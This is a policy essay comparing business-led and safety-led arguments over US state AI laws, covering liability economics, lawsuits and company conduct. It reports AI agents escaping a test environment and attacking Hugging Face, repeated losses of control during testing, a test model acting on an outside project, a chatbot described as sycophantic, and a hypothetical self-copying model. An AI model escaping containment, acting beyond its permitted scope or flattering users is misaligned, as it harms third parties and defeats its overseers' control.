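# Does Market Safety Justify State AI Laws? The Business-Led and Safety-Led Cases

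## The two cases and the state laws they dispute

State legislatures have written most US law specific to artificial intelligence (AI). Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws that states passed in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026. A handful govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes usually define by the computing power used to train them. The others cover subjects such as hiring software, companion chatbots and health insurance. Technology companies, investors, legislators and safety advocates disagree about whether these laws protect anyone, and much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the laws are for.

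Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued one side of the dispute for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, in their September paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They wrote that many state AI bills require developers to follow expensive procedures that "don't meaningfully improve safety" and could even lower the quality of their products. The other side argues that frontier AI can injure people who never bought or used it, so the market doesn't protect them. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made a version of this argument when he signed a frontier AI law in July 2026. Without guardrails, he said, a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", as reported by Capitol News Illinois.

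Each claim is part of a broader way of judging AI rules. In the business-led framing, the first test of a rule is its effect on innovation, competition and cost, and the assumption is that markets and existing law supply safety. In the safety-led framing, the first test is whether the rule reduces serious harm, and the assumption is that markets supply too little protection. The labels describe arguments rather than people, and a company or legislator may use both.

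### The business-led case

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. AI companies need customers, and customers abandon products that fail or embarrass them. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make their products safe, whatever the statute book contains.
2. Where the commercial reason falls short, existing law takes over. Fraud and hiring discrimination are illegal with or without AI, and people whom a careless company injures can sue it.
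3. State laws on AI development mostly add procedures, such as safety protocols, evaluations, disclosures and audits. Nobody has shown that these procedures lead to safer models.
4. Procedures cost money and attention. Startups without a legal department feel this most, and effort that goes into assessing remote catastrophes cannot go into fixing everyday faults.
5. Developers offer the same model across the whole country, so one state's rules bind companies everywhere, and several states' rules may conflict.

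It follows that states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the rules for building models to Congress.

Perault and Ramaswamy support the point about procedures with a thought experiment in which a malicious developer could legally release harmful technology as long as it built a compliance department. They add that rules for a particular technology become outdated, citing a 1998 children's online safety law that lists the fax machine as a way for parents to give consent. A law against people who commit fraud with AI avoids this problem because the conduct it prohibits stays the same when the tools change.

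The business-led case leaves room for some regulation of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants "targeted, practical safeguards" that hold the appropriate actors accountable for harmful conduct, and a consistent national approach (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). It objects to broad definitions, open-ended liability and rules that differ from state to state.

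### The safety-led case

This argument starts from the victims:

1. A frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or it could slip out of its developer's control. Such events may be unlikely, but the harm could be enormous.
2. Most of the victims would be neither buyers nor users of the model. They have no purchase to withhold and no contract to enforce. Economists call a cost of this kind, which falls on people outside the transaction that causes it, an externality.
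3. Because the developer does not bear the whole cost of a disaster, it has reason to spend less on prevention than the public would want.
4. Existing law works mainly after the harm, and it may not reach AI developers at all.
5. Outsiders cannot easily see how dangerous a model is, because the developer holds the test results.
6. Congress has not set binding rules for frontier models.

States should therefore require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks and to show the public and regulators how they do it. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

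The premise about existing law matters most here because it directly answers the business-led case. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* accuses the industry of telling legislatures that general law already covers AI, then arguing in court that the same law does not fit when plaintiffs sue under it. The article cites pending lawsuits over chatbots, suicide and violence in which developers have argued that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to a chatbot for therapy. If those defences succeed against a developer's own users, a stranger harmed by someone else's use of the model would presumably find it even harder to hold the developer liable. The courts may reject the defences, which would greatly weaken the premise.

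### What "market safety" can mean

People on both sides don't always mean the same thing by "safety." "Market safety" has no settled definition and can cover at least three situations.

Market safety, in its most natural sense, is the safety of AI products for the people and firms that buy and use them. Suppose a retailer buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and the chatbot keeps inventing refund terms. The retailer loses money, complains and takes its business elsewhere. The seller soon hears about the fault because it harms the firm that pays for the product.

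Now suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers. The product worked well for the developer's customer, the attacker, but it harmed a hospital that had bought nothing from the developer. This is a failure of public safety, which means protecting everyone, including people who neither buy nor use the product. Customer satisfaction is therefore not evidence of public safety.

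A bank that puts off buying AI because it cannot tell reliable systems from unreliable ones has a different problem. It lacks confidence, though nobody has been harmed, and a rule that gave buyers trustworthy information might increase sales. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relies on this sense of market safety when it argues that a national law built on the states' work could raise trust in American technology abroad. But greater confidence does not always mean greater safety, since buyers may trust a dangerous product or avoid a sound one.

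The two cases conflict less than they appear to, because some claims concern buyers' safety and others concern the public's. The argument that developers build safe products because customers demand them is about buyers, and so, for the most part, is the worry that catastrophe assessments will draw effort away from routine faults. The frontier laws address only extreme risks to public safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An attack that closed one hospital for a week could do real harm to the public and still fall below that threshold.

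The a16z claim is harder to classify. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that the laws would make a state's residents much safer, and residents include people who don't buy AI. Read that way, the claim is about public safety, and evidence that companies sell reliable chatbots cannot confirm it. Conversely, an attack on a hospital would not show that AI products fail the people who buy them.

### Frontier laws, use laws and disclosure laws

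State AI laws fall roughly into three kinds, according to what triggers the duty.

Frontier safety laws apply to developers of very large AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. Illinois became the third state when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must, among other things, publish a safety framework (a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk) and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a dangerous loss of control over it. These laws attract a lot of attention, but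 few state AI bills address frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) placed only 2.9% of state AI bills in its frontier and foundation model category, compared with 9.6% for employment and 8.8% for health.

Laws on particular uses apply to anyone who uses or sells AI for a given purpose. Some states require employers to check automated hiring tools for racial and gender bias. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe a California bill, SB 947, that would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or firing someone. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision as of mid-September. States are now most active on chatbots that act as companions, often for children. Brennen counted 14 new laws on them in the first half of 2026, eight from states under full Republican control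 and six from states under full Democratic control. Most of these laws require operators to deal with self-harm and with sexual content involving minors.

Disclosure and content laws apply to anyone who publishes AI-generated material or deploys a public-facing AI system. In 2025, Maine began requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are talking to AI. California's AB 853, which Center Forward (2026) lists among the state's more targeted measures, concerns labelling AI-generated content. Other bills deal with watermarks or digital replicas of real people.

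The categories overlap. Companion-chatbot laws usually include a disclosure duty, which requires operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human. Epstein Becker Green observes that employment laws began with notices to job applicants and have since moved on to audits and duties to prevent discrimination.

Even so, a conclusion about one kind of law may not hold for the others. The frontier laws limit the cost to startups by applying their heaviest duties only above a revenue threshold of $500 million. Chatbot laws have no comparable limit, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from a group that represents startups, warns that they matter to any young company whose product has a conversational interface. The complaint about a patchwork, meaning different state rules for the same national product, is also stronger for chatbot and hiring rules, which vary much more than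 the frontier laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three frontier laws, although Levi and colleagues still count the Illinois act as part of "an emerging patchwork".

The evidence differs too. A hiring tool makes thousands of decisions, and an auditor can count how many applicants from each group it rejects. No comparable record exists for catastrophes, which are rare or have not happened yet. Evidence on whether hiring audits work would therefore not show whether safety frameworks prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack.

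Perault and Ramaswamy criticise New York's RAISE Act alongside California's AB 1018 and Colorado's SB 205, which both concern discrimination by automated systems. Colorado has since scaled its law back. They write that neither RAISE nor AB 1018 contains any provision that strengthens protection against harmful AI. But the version of RAISE they were discussing required more than paperwork. Developers had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and Perault and Ramaswamy warned that the act could stop a developer from releasing a model. New York rewrote the act in 2026, so their objections may not apply to the current text.

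Views on the different kinds of law vary. Perault and Ramaswamy raise no constitutional objection to a New York proposal that would impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, but they oppose New York's frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, is more supportive of frontier laws. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

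### What a state law has to show

The dispute involves three questions: whether the market supplies enough safety, whether these laws add any, and whether states should be the ones to act. People often treat an answer to one as if it settled another. A supporter of a state law has to be right that the market leaves a gap, that the law narrows it at a reasonable cost, and that the state is a suitable government to pass it, while an opponent needs to refute only one of these claims. Perault and Ramaswamy, for instance, could be wrong about how well markets protect people and still be right that a given law does nothing, or that the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade forbid it.

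Many answers combine parts of both cases. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports on the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require transparency, independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers under one national standard. Its sponsors evidently think that the market leaves a gap and that rules much like the states' would help fill it, but they want Congress to make them. Pritzker also said that Congress ought to pass such a law. The practical disagreement is largely over what states should do until Congress acts. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that congressional inaction does not entitle states to pass sweeping laws of their own. CSIS treats the states as test beds, noting that the heaviest proposals have failed, that more moderate ones have become law, and that Congress can learn from both.

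If Congress acts, much will depend on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states adopt stricter rules, whereas a federal ceiling prevents stricter state rules. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, criticized an early draft of the FRONTIER Act because it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The sponsors then narrowed the bill. According to Capitol Releases, the July version would displace state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers, and would leave child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states.

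## How markets can reward AI safety

In the business-led case, customers push developers towards safer products. For this to work, a buyer must notice that a product has failed and work out that the AI caused the failure, rather than an employee or another supplier. The buyer must then switch to a rival, demand better terms or sue. The developer must lose more from this than the repair would have cost, and must respond by making the next repair before anyone complains.

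The market's reward for safety depends heavily on whether customers discover faults. Suppose a fault would cost $2 million to repair, and would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales and damages if customers discovered it. If the developer is certain they will, it will make the repair. If the chance of discovery is only one in ten, the expected loss is $1 million, and the developer expects to save money by doing nothing. Injury to the victims affects this calculation only to the extent that it costs the developer money.

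### What buyers have to be able to see

Reputation can reward safety without lawyers or regulators, but only if buyers can see or hear about failures and compare products. Buyers do have alternatives. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Comparing products on safety is harder. Although a shopper can tell within minutes that a chatbot invents refund terms, a parent cannot tell how often one encourages suicidal teenagers, because those conversations take place on other people's phones.

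R Street argues that private firms could set standards and vouch for products. A firm whose assurances proved worthless would lose credibility and money, much as a credit-rating agency or an insurer might. This argument is theoretical, and the record of the rating agencies gives reason to doubt it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the issuers of those securities paid their fees. The same article notes that AI models are so complex that regulators depend on the industry's expertise. Most customers presumably know less than regulators do.

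A large business customer can find out more because it can ask questions before it signs a contract. It can also require test results, security audits, prompt notice of breaches and compensation for failures, though it still needs some way to check that the developer kept its word. The US government shows how far a powerful buyer can take such demands. In its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that vendors wait 8 to 12 months for the Defense Department to authorise cloud products and AI models. Adding AI features to a service already approved under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, often means repeating the whole certification. Vendors evidently put up with this to win the business. But the Chamber, a business lobby, wants faster approval and temporary waivers,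 which suggests that even advocates of market discipline find it burdensome when a customer applies it.

Few private firms could make a leading developer wait a year. FedRAMP protects the buyer's own data and systems, so a model could pass its review and still help a stranger attack a hospital. Contracts between companies may well contain similar terms, but the terms alone would not show that anyone is safer. Showing that would require comparing failure rates among similar customers with strict and lax contracts, and companies rarely publish their contracts or their failures.

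Share prices could provide another test. An event study compares how a company's shares moved around the day of an AI failure with how they would have been expected to move given the rest of the market, and treats the difference as investors' estimate of the damage. The method suits AI poorly. Alphabet earns much of its money from advertising, so a serious chatbot failure might barely move its share price. A fall would also not reveal whether investors feared customer losses, lawsuits or new regulation. Cancellations would be more direct evidence, if a researcher could compare them with cancellations at a rival that had no such failure. R Street's prediction that failing firms lose credibility and money is plausible, but its case depends on how large those losses are, and it cites neither kind of study.

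Suing requires the most knowledge, because a person must know that they were harmed, that an AI system contributed, and that the law gives them a claim. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her won't know she might have a claim. Consumer-protection law helps because a state attorney general can act for the public and demand internal documents that customers would not see.

### The case for relying on existing law

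Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, argues that this legal backstop already covers most harms from AI. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025), he told a House subcommittee that every state has general laws that can address real-world harms from AI applications. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office as saying that consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Like Perault and Ramaswamy, he thinks states should police harmful uses and leave frontier models to Congress.

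The Chamber makes much the same argument. Its chief policy officer, Bradley (2025), wrote that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already pursue deceptive business practices and civil rights violations whether or not AI is involved, and that state attorneys general can enforce any law that applies to all technologies. AEI (the American Enterprise Institute) also gives a long list of existing controls, including the power to order recalls of defective products and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

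The U.S. Chamber of Commerce therefore argues that legislatures should act only where they find a gap. Its technology policy head, Jordan Crenshaw, gave deepfakes as an example, according to the Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation* (2025). He also contrasted two uses of algorithms. An employer that relies entirely on a biased algorithm can do real damage to an applicant, whereas a ban on algorithms that assign drivers to passengers would cost a ride-hailing company a great deal. A rule that treated both as "high-risk AI" would obscure this difference. The Chamber's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) presents the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, as the right way to fill a gap.

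AEI also argues that even a mildly useful-looking rule should have to offer more than the value of waiting, since a legislature that waits keeps its options open and learns more about the technology. This argument is persuasive when the harms from waiting are small and a later law can correct them. It is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because the need for a law may become clear only through the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

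How much does existing law cover? Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, examined housing, employment, lending, insurance and the information environment. They found broad coverage of familiar wrongs. Federal bans on employment discrimination apply to decisions made with AI, and a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when an algorithm made the decision. They also found gaps:

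- No federal or state law required insurers to test whether their AI models made accurate decisions.
- Most states did not stop insurers from using data that stands in for a protected trait such as religion.
- Antitrust law often requires proof of an agreement, which is difficult when competing landlords simply follow the same pricing software.

General consumer-protection statutes allow a state to act after harm occurs but do not require anyone to test a system beforehand.

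So Thierer and the Chamber are largely right that existing laws cover discrimination, fraud and deception involving AI, but their case is weaker on prevention. Some of their usual opponents agree about coverage. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, also insists that no law exempts AI. According to an article in Lawfare, existing statutes and liability law cover AI's harms but will probably not be enough by themselves. The two sides mainly disagree about whether existing laws act early enough and with enough force.

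The Chamber relies on discrimination law to police AI, but its 2025 letter asks that discrimination claims involving AI require proof of intent. Current federal law on hiring and housing also covers unintended disparities. Babwah Brennen and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to know exactly how a model reaches a decision, so an intent requirement would shield many biased systems from such claims. The Chamber also opposes letting individuals sue under privacy law. Both positions may have merits, such as fewer weak lawsuits, but they reduce the legal pressure that is supposed to make new AI laws unnecessary.

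Thierer makes a more important exception for frontier models. He wants two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to oversee the models' safety and security, with more authority and money if they need it. He objects to state frontier laws mainly because states lack the expertise and the access to classified intelligence, and because their rules spill over into other states. He does not argue that reputation and lawsuits are enough to control the most dangerous models.

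### Lawsuits and product changes at OpenAI

The suits against OpenAI, which began with private plaintiffs, test existing law. By September 2025 OpenAI was facing a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or prone to flatter users and agree with whatever they said (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)).

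States joined in 2026. Florida sued on 1 June, and later that month a coalition led by New York and California opened an investigation. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. California sued on 16 November, and Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, reported Oregon's suit the next day.

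*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. The complaints describe a chatbot that assisted with violence or suicide, or failed to discourage it, gave dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions. The states are using existing law in the way Thierer and the Chamber say it can be used. Enforcement against false safety claims also supports the reputation channel, since parents who believe such claims have no reason to look for a safer product. The states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation (Radar Digital, *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks*, 2026). Because the product has so many users, the total could be very large, depending on how the courts count violations.

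OpenAI changed ChatGPT as the suits accumulated. In June 2026, during the states' investigation, it said that the latest version had more safeguards for vulnerable users (Miller, 2026, in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*). In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. In its reply to the October suits, it also listed parental controls and reminders to take a break (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

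The timing fits the theory that lawsuits make products safer, but it also fits other explanations. The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, states passed several companion-chatbot laws in 2026, and press coverage was very negative throughout. A better test would date the safety changes at several chatbot companies, including some that were sued early and others that were sued late or never, and check whether the changes cluster after the suits.

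New safety features also don't necessarily make teenagers safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they did (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The same article notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before August. It is therefore still unclear whether the August changes reduced harm.

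Customers seem to have applied less pressure than lawyers. The states themselves say ChatGPT still held nearly half of the American market in October 2026, a year after the first of these cases drew national attention. Its share might have been higher without the bad publicity, but there is no sign that users left in large numbers. The product works for most users, who never experience the failures described in the complaints.

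Legal pressure can be slow. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to stronger child-safety measures in a settlement that Fortune put at $18 billion. The settlement is strong evidence that consumer-protection suits can change a technology company's conduct, but 42 attorneys general had sued in 2023. A child who was 13 then was about 16 when Meta settled.

California's suit goes beyond harm to users. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for its experiments, that it learned of the attack only when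 Hugging Face told it, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state relies on its unfair-competition statute and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. If the state wins, it will have shown that general law can cover a frontier developer's internal testing, which would support the business-led case.

No customer could have used the market to prevent this incident, however, because nothing was on sale and the tests were private. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. If the report is right, commercial pressure made the tests less safe.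 Even the attorney general had trouble getting inside information. According to the complaint, subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over something every major AI lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it casts doubt on reputation as a safeguard, since customers who left OpenAI in protest would find the same problem at its competitors.

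The incident prompted some private action. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July (Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the government not to ban AI models that anyone can download (Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*), so their concern for security is hard to separate from their lobbying.

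### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

Three months before the Hugging Face attack, another developer, Anthropic, restricted access to its best model. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) reports that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it restricted the model to give the software industry time to prepare.

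Holding back Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic money. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's previous leading model, according to WaveSpeed, an AI vendor. Many programmers would have paid for that improvement. If the market produced this restraint, that would be strong evidence for the business-led case.

Commercial interests can reasonably explain the restriction on Mythos. The Glasswing partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, which run much of the software that Mythos could attack and are the kind of customers AI companies most want. A wave of break-ins traced to Mythos would have hurt them and invited lawsuits. The restriction also advertised how capable the model was. On this account, the market worked because the potential victims happened to include some of the world's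 largest buyers of AI. It would offer much less protection against a danger to people with no purchasing power.

Fear of regulation explains less of Anthropic's decision. California's SB 53 was already law, but it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a vendor's blog and not a strong source, says that Mythos prompted the Trump administration to consider government oversight of models before their release. If so, the proposal came after the decision and cannot have caused it, although Anthropic may have anticipated it.

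The third possibility is that Anthropic meant what it said. It published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never done this for a model it was not selling. Caution about lawsuits would not have required so much disclosure. But the report was also excellent publicity, and a company acting only from commercial caution would have given the same public reasons.

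Anthropic's internal records would be better evidence. They might show whether customers asked for the restriction, how much revenue the company expected to lose, and whether it chose the rule before it knew the cost. Its behaviour under pressure would also help. A company following its own aims should hold back even when a rival releases something similar, and even when the people at risk are not its customers, whereas one following the market should stop holding back once restraint loses it business.

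Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The two-month delay does not settle the company's motive, because one would expect it whether Anthropic wanted to give defenders time or to start selling as soon as it could do so without a disaster. Anthropic does not seem to have invented the danger for marketing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though it was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

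Commercial caution and the company's own aims probably both played a part, though the public record doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison with OpenAI is some evidence that the company's own choices mattered. Both firms sold similar products under much the same laws in 2026, yet the company delayed a release on safety grounds while OpenAI, if the New York Times report is right, hurried its tests to meet a release date. The comparison is rough because a decision to sell a model differs from the security of internal tests, and two episodes are little evidence of either company's overall record. But to the extent that restraint depends on who runs a company, a legislature cannot assume that the next developer will show it.

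## Why markets may underprotect the public from frontier AI

Economists who study accidents have found several reasons why a developer may have too little financial reason to avoid harming strangers. The harm may fall on people who were not part of the sale, the developer may be unable to pay for it, or buyers may not recognise a safer model. A developer that takes its time can also lose business to rivals, and rivals can copy safety research they did not pay for. A remedy for one of these market failures may not fix another.

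### Harm to people outside the sale

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes "product accidents," which hurt customers, from "non-product accidents," which hurt third parties. This matches the distinction between market safety and public safety. Trout's example of a large non-product accident is a model that copies itself out of a test and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The example was hypothetical in December 2025, but seven months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in much the same way.

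Harm to strangers is an externality, so a developer can ignore it unless the law makes the developer pay for it. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that liability matters more for non-product accidents because market forces do less to prevent them.

Someone other than the developer may be running the model. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a model in one of its tests had acted against a real software project that was not part of the test. The institute said no harm resulted.

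An externality gives a developer too little reason to take care, but the developer may still take some care because many precautions protect both customers and strangers. A company that wants to sell AI agents to banks has to stop them from entering systems they aren't authorized to use, and the same controls protect everyone else's systems. The problem is greatest where the interests of customers and strangers differ, as with a safeguard that makes a model less useful to terrorists but also less useful to biologists.

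### When liability costs less than care

Lawsuits can turn harm to strangers into a cost for the developer. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis of accident law, asks when they do this well enough and when the state should set safety rules instead. The answer depends on four things:

- whether firms or the government know more about the risk;
- whether firms could pay for the harm they cause;
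- whether they would face a suit at all;
- what each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when firms know more than the government, because each firm can choose the cheapest way to avoid harm. Regulation is better suited to firms that could not pay for the harm they cause or would often escape suit, because the penalty they expect is too small. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Both arguments apply to frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, but the damage from a disaster could exceed their assets, and victims could have trouble tracing it to them.

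Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on precautions that cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm (probability times size) falls from $5 billion to $1 billion. Society avoids $4 billion in expected harm by spending $1 billion, so the developer ought to take the precautions. But the developer compares the $1 billion with what it would save in damages, which depends on how often courts would hold it liable and how much of its assets they could take.

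| Who bears the cost | Expected cost without care ($bn) | Expected cost with care ($bn) | Saving ($bn) | Worth spending $1bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Firm with $50bn, always liable | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | No |
| Firm with $125bn, always liable | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Break-even |
| Firm with $500bn, liable one time in five | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | No |
| Firm with $50bn, liable one time in five | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | No |

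The firm with $50 billion skips the precautions because it cannot lose more than it has. A $500 billion disaster costs it no more than a $50 billion one. It is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages it might cause, so liability does not fully deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proves that a firm liable for all the harm it causes takes no care at all if its assets are low enough, and that above that point its care rises with its assets.

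Shavell also shows that such firms do too much of the dangerous activity. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, the firm with $50 billion in the AI example would launch a carelessly developed model that brought it $1 billion in profit, because its expected damages are only $500 million, even though the expected harm to everyone else is $5 billion.

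The table assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing, so by taking care the $50 billion firm would save its entire expected payment of $0.5 billion. The break-even point falls from $125 billion in assets to $100 billion. Shavell finds that, in general, negligence gives judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to take care, provided that courts can tell what proper care was. That is hard for courts to do when a technology's own developers disagree about proper care.

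Even the firm with $500 billion, which could pay for the whole disaster, skips the precautions because it expects to escape liability four times in five. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the disappearing defendant problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* and distinguish it from inability to pay. An AI developer could escape liability because investigators never learn which model an attacker used, or because a court blames only the attacker or decides that the developer owed strangers no duty of care. The one-in-five chance of being held liable is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. In this example, the chance would have to exceed one in four for the rich developer to take precautions.

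Using figures from mid-2025, Trout examined which AI developers would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay, if they faced a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because they were losing money but might have been able to raise more from investors. Trout had previously thought that developers being judgment-proof was the industry's main problem, and reports being surprised that other problems mattered more.

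That conclusion is sound for a $20 billion disaster, but the figure is based on the most insurance a company can buy, not on how bad a disaster could be. The conclusion applies less widely to a $500 billion disaster, though a technology giant with more than $125 billion within a court's reach would still take the precautions in the example if it were sure of being held liable. The state frontier laws count property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, and a company with $50 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage in full. Inability to pay is therefore mainly a problem with startups and with the very worst outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown enormously since mid-2025 and can probably pay much more than they could then.

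The simple model also leaves out some reasons for companies to be careful. A bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its current assets, and its executives may care about things other than money. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but it seems right to look for other pressures on these companies.

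### What buyers can see and what they will pay for

Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and one has spent $1 billion making its model less dangerous. If buyers cannot see the difference, they will pay the same for both, and the careful developer will earn less. In economic models, the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further sellers' care generally falls below the level that would be best for society. Reputation can make up for some of the missing information, as supporters of the business-led case argue. But in the research Trout reviews, reputation works less well as the number of competitors rises and their products become more alike.

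Buyers can find out about some of AI's faults. Public rankings compare how often models invent facts, and reviewers complain about bad code. Businesses have more trouble foreseeing what will happen once they use an AI system throughout their operations, because the systems are complicated, change quickly and learn from data that outsiders cannot inspect. Insurers and certifiers have begun selling services to help. Munich Re, Chubb and several startups offer cover for AI failures, and an insurer that must pay for failures has good reason to check the product first. Since this cover has both buyers and sellers, Trout sees little reason for government to intervene in routine product accidents, which supports the business-led case on market safety.

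But better information alone would not protect third parties. A perfectly informed company might still choose the model that writes slightly better code over the one that is harder for terrorists to misuse.

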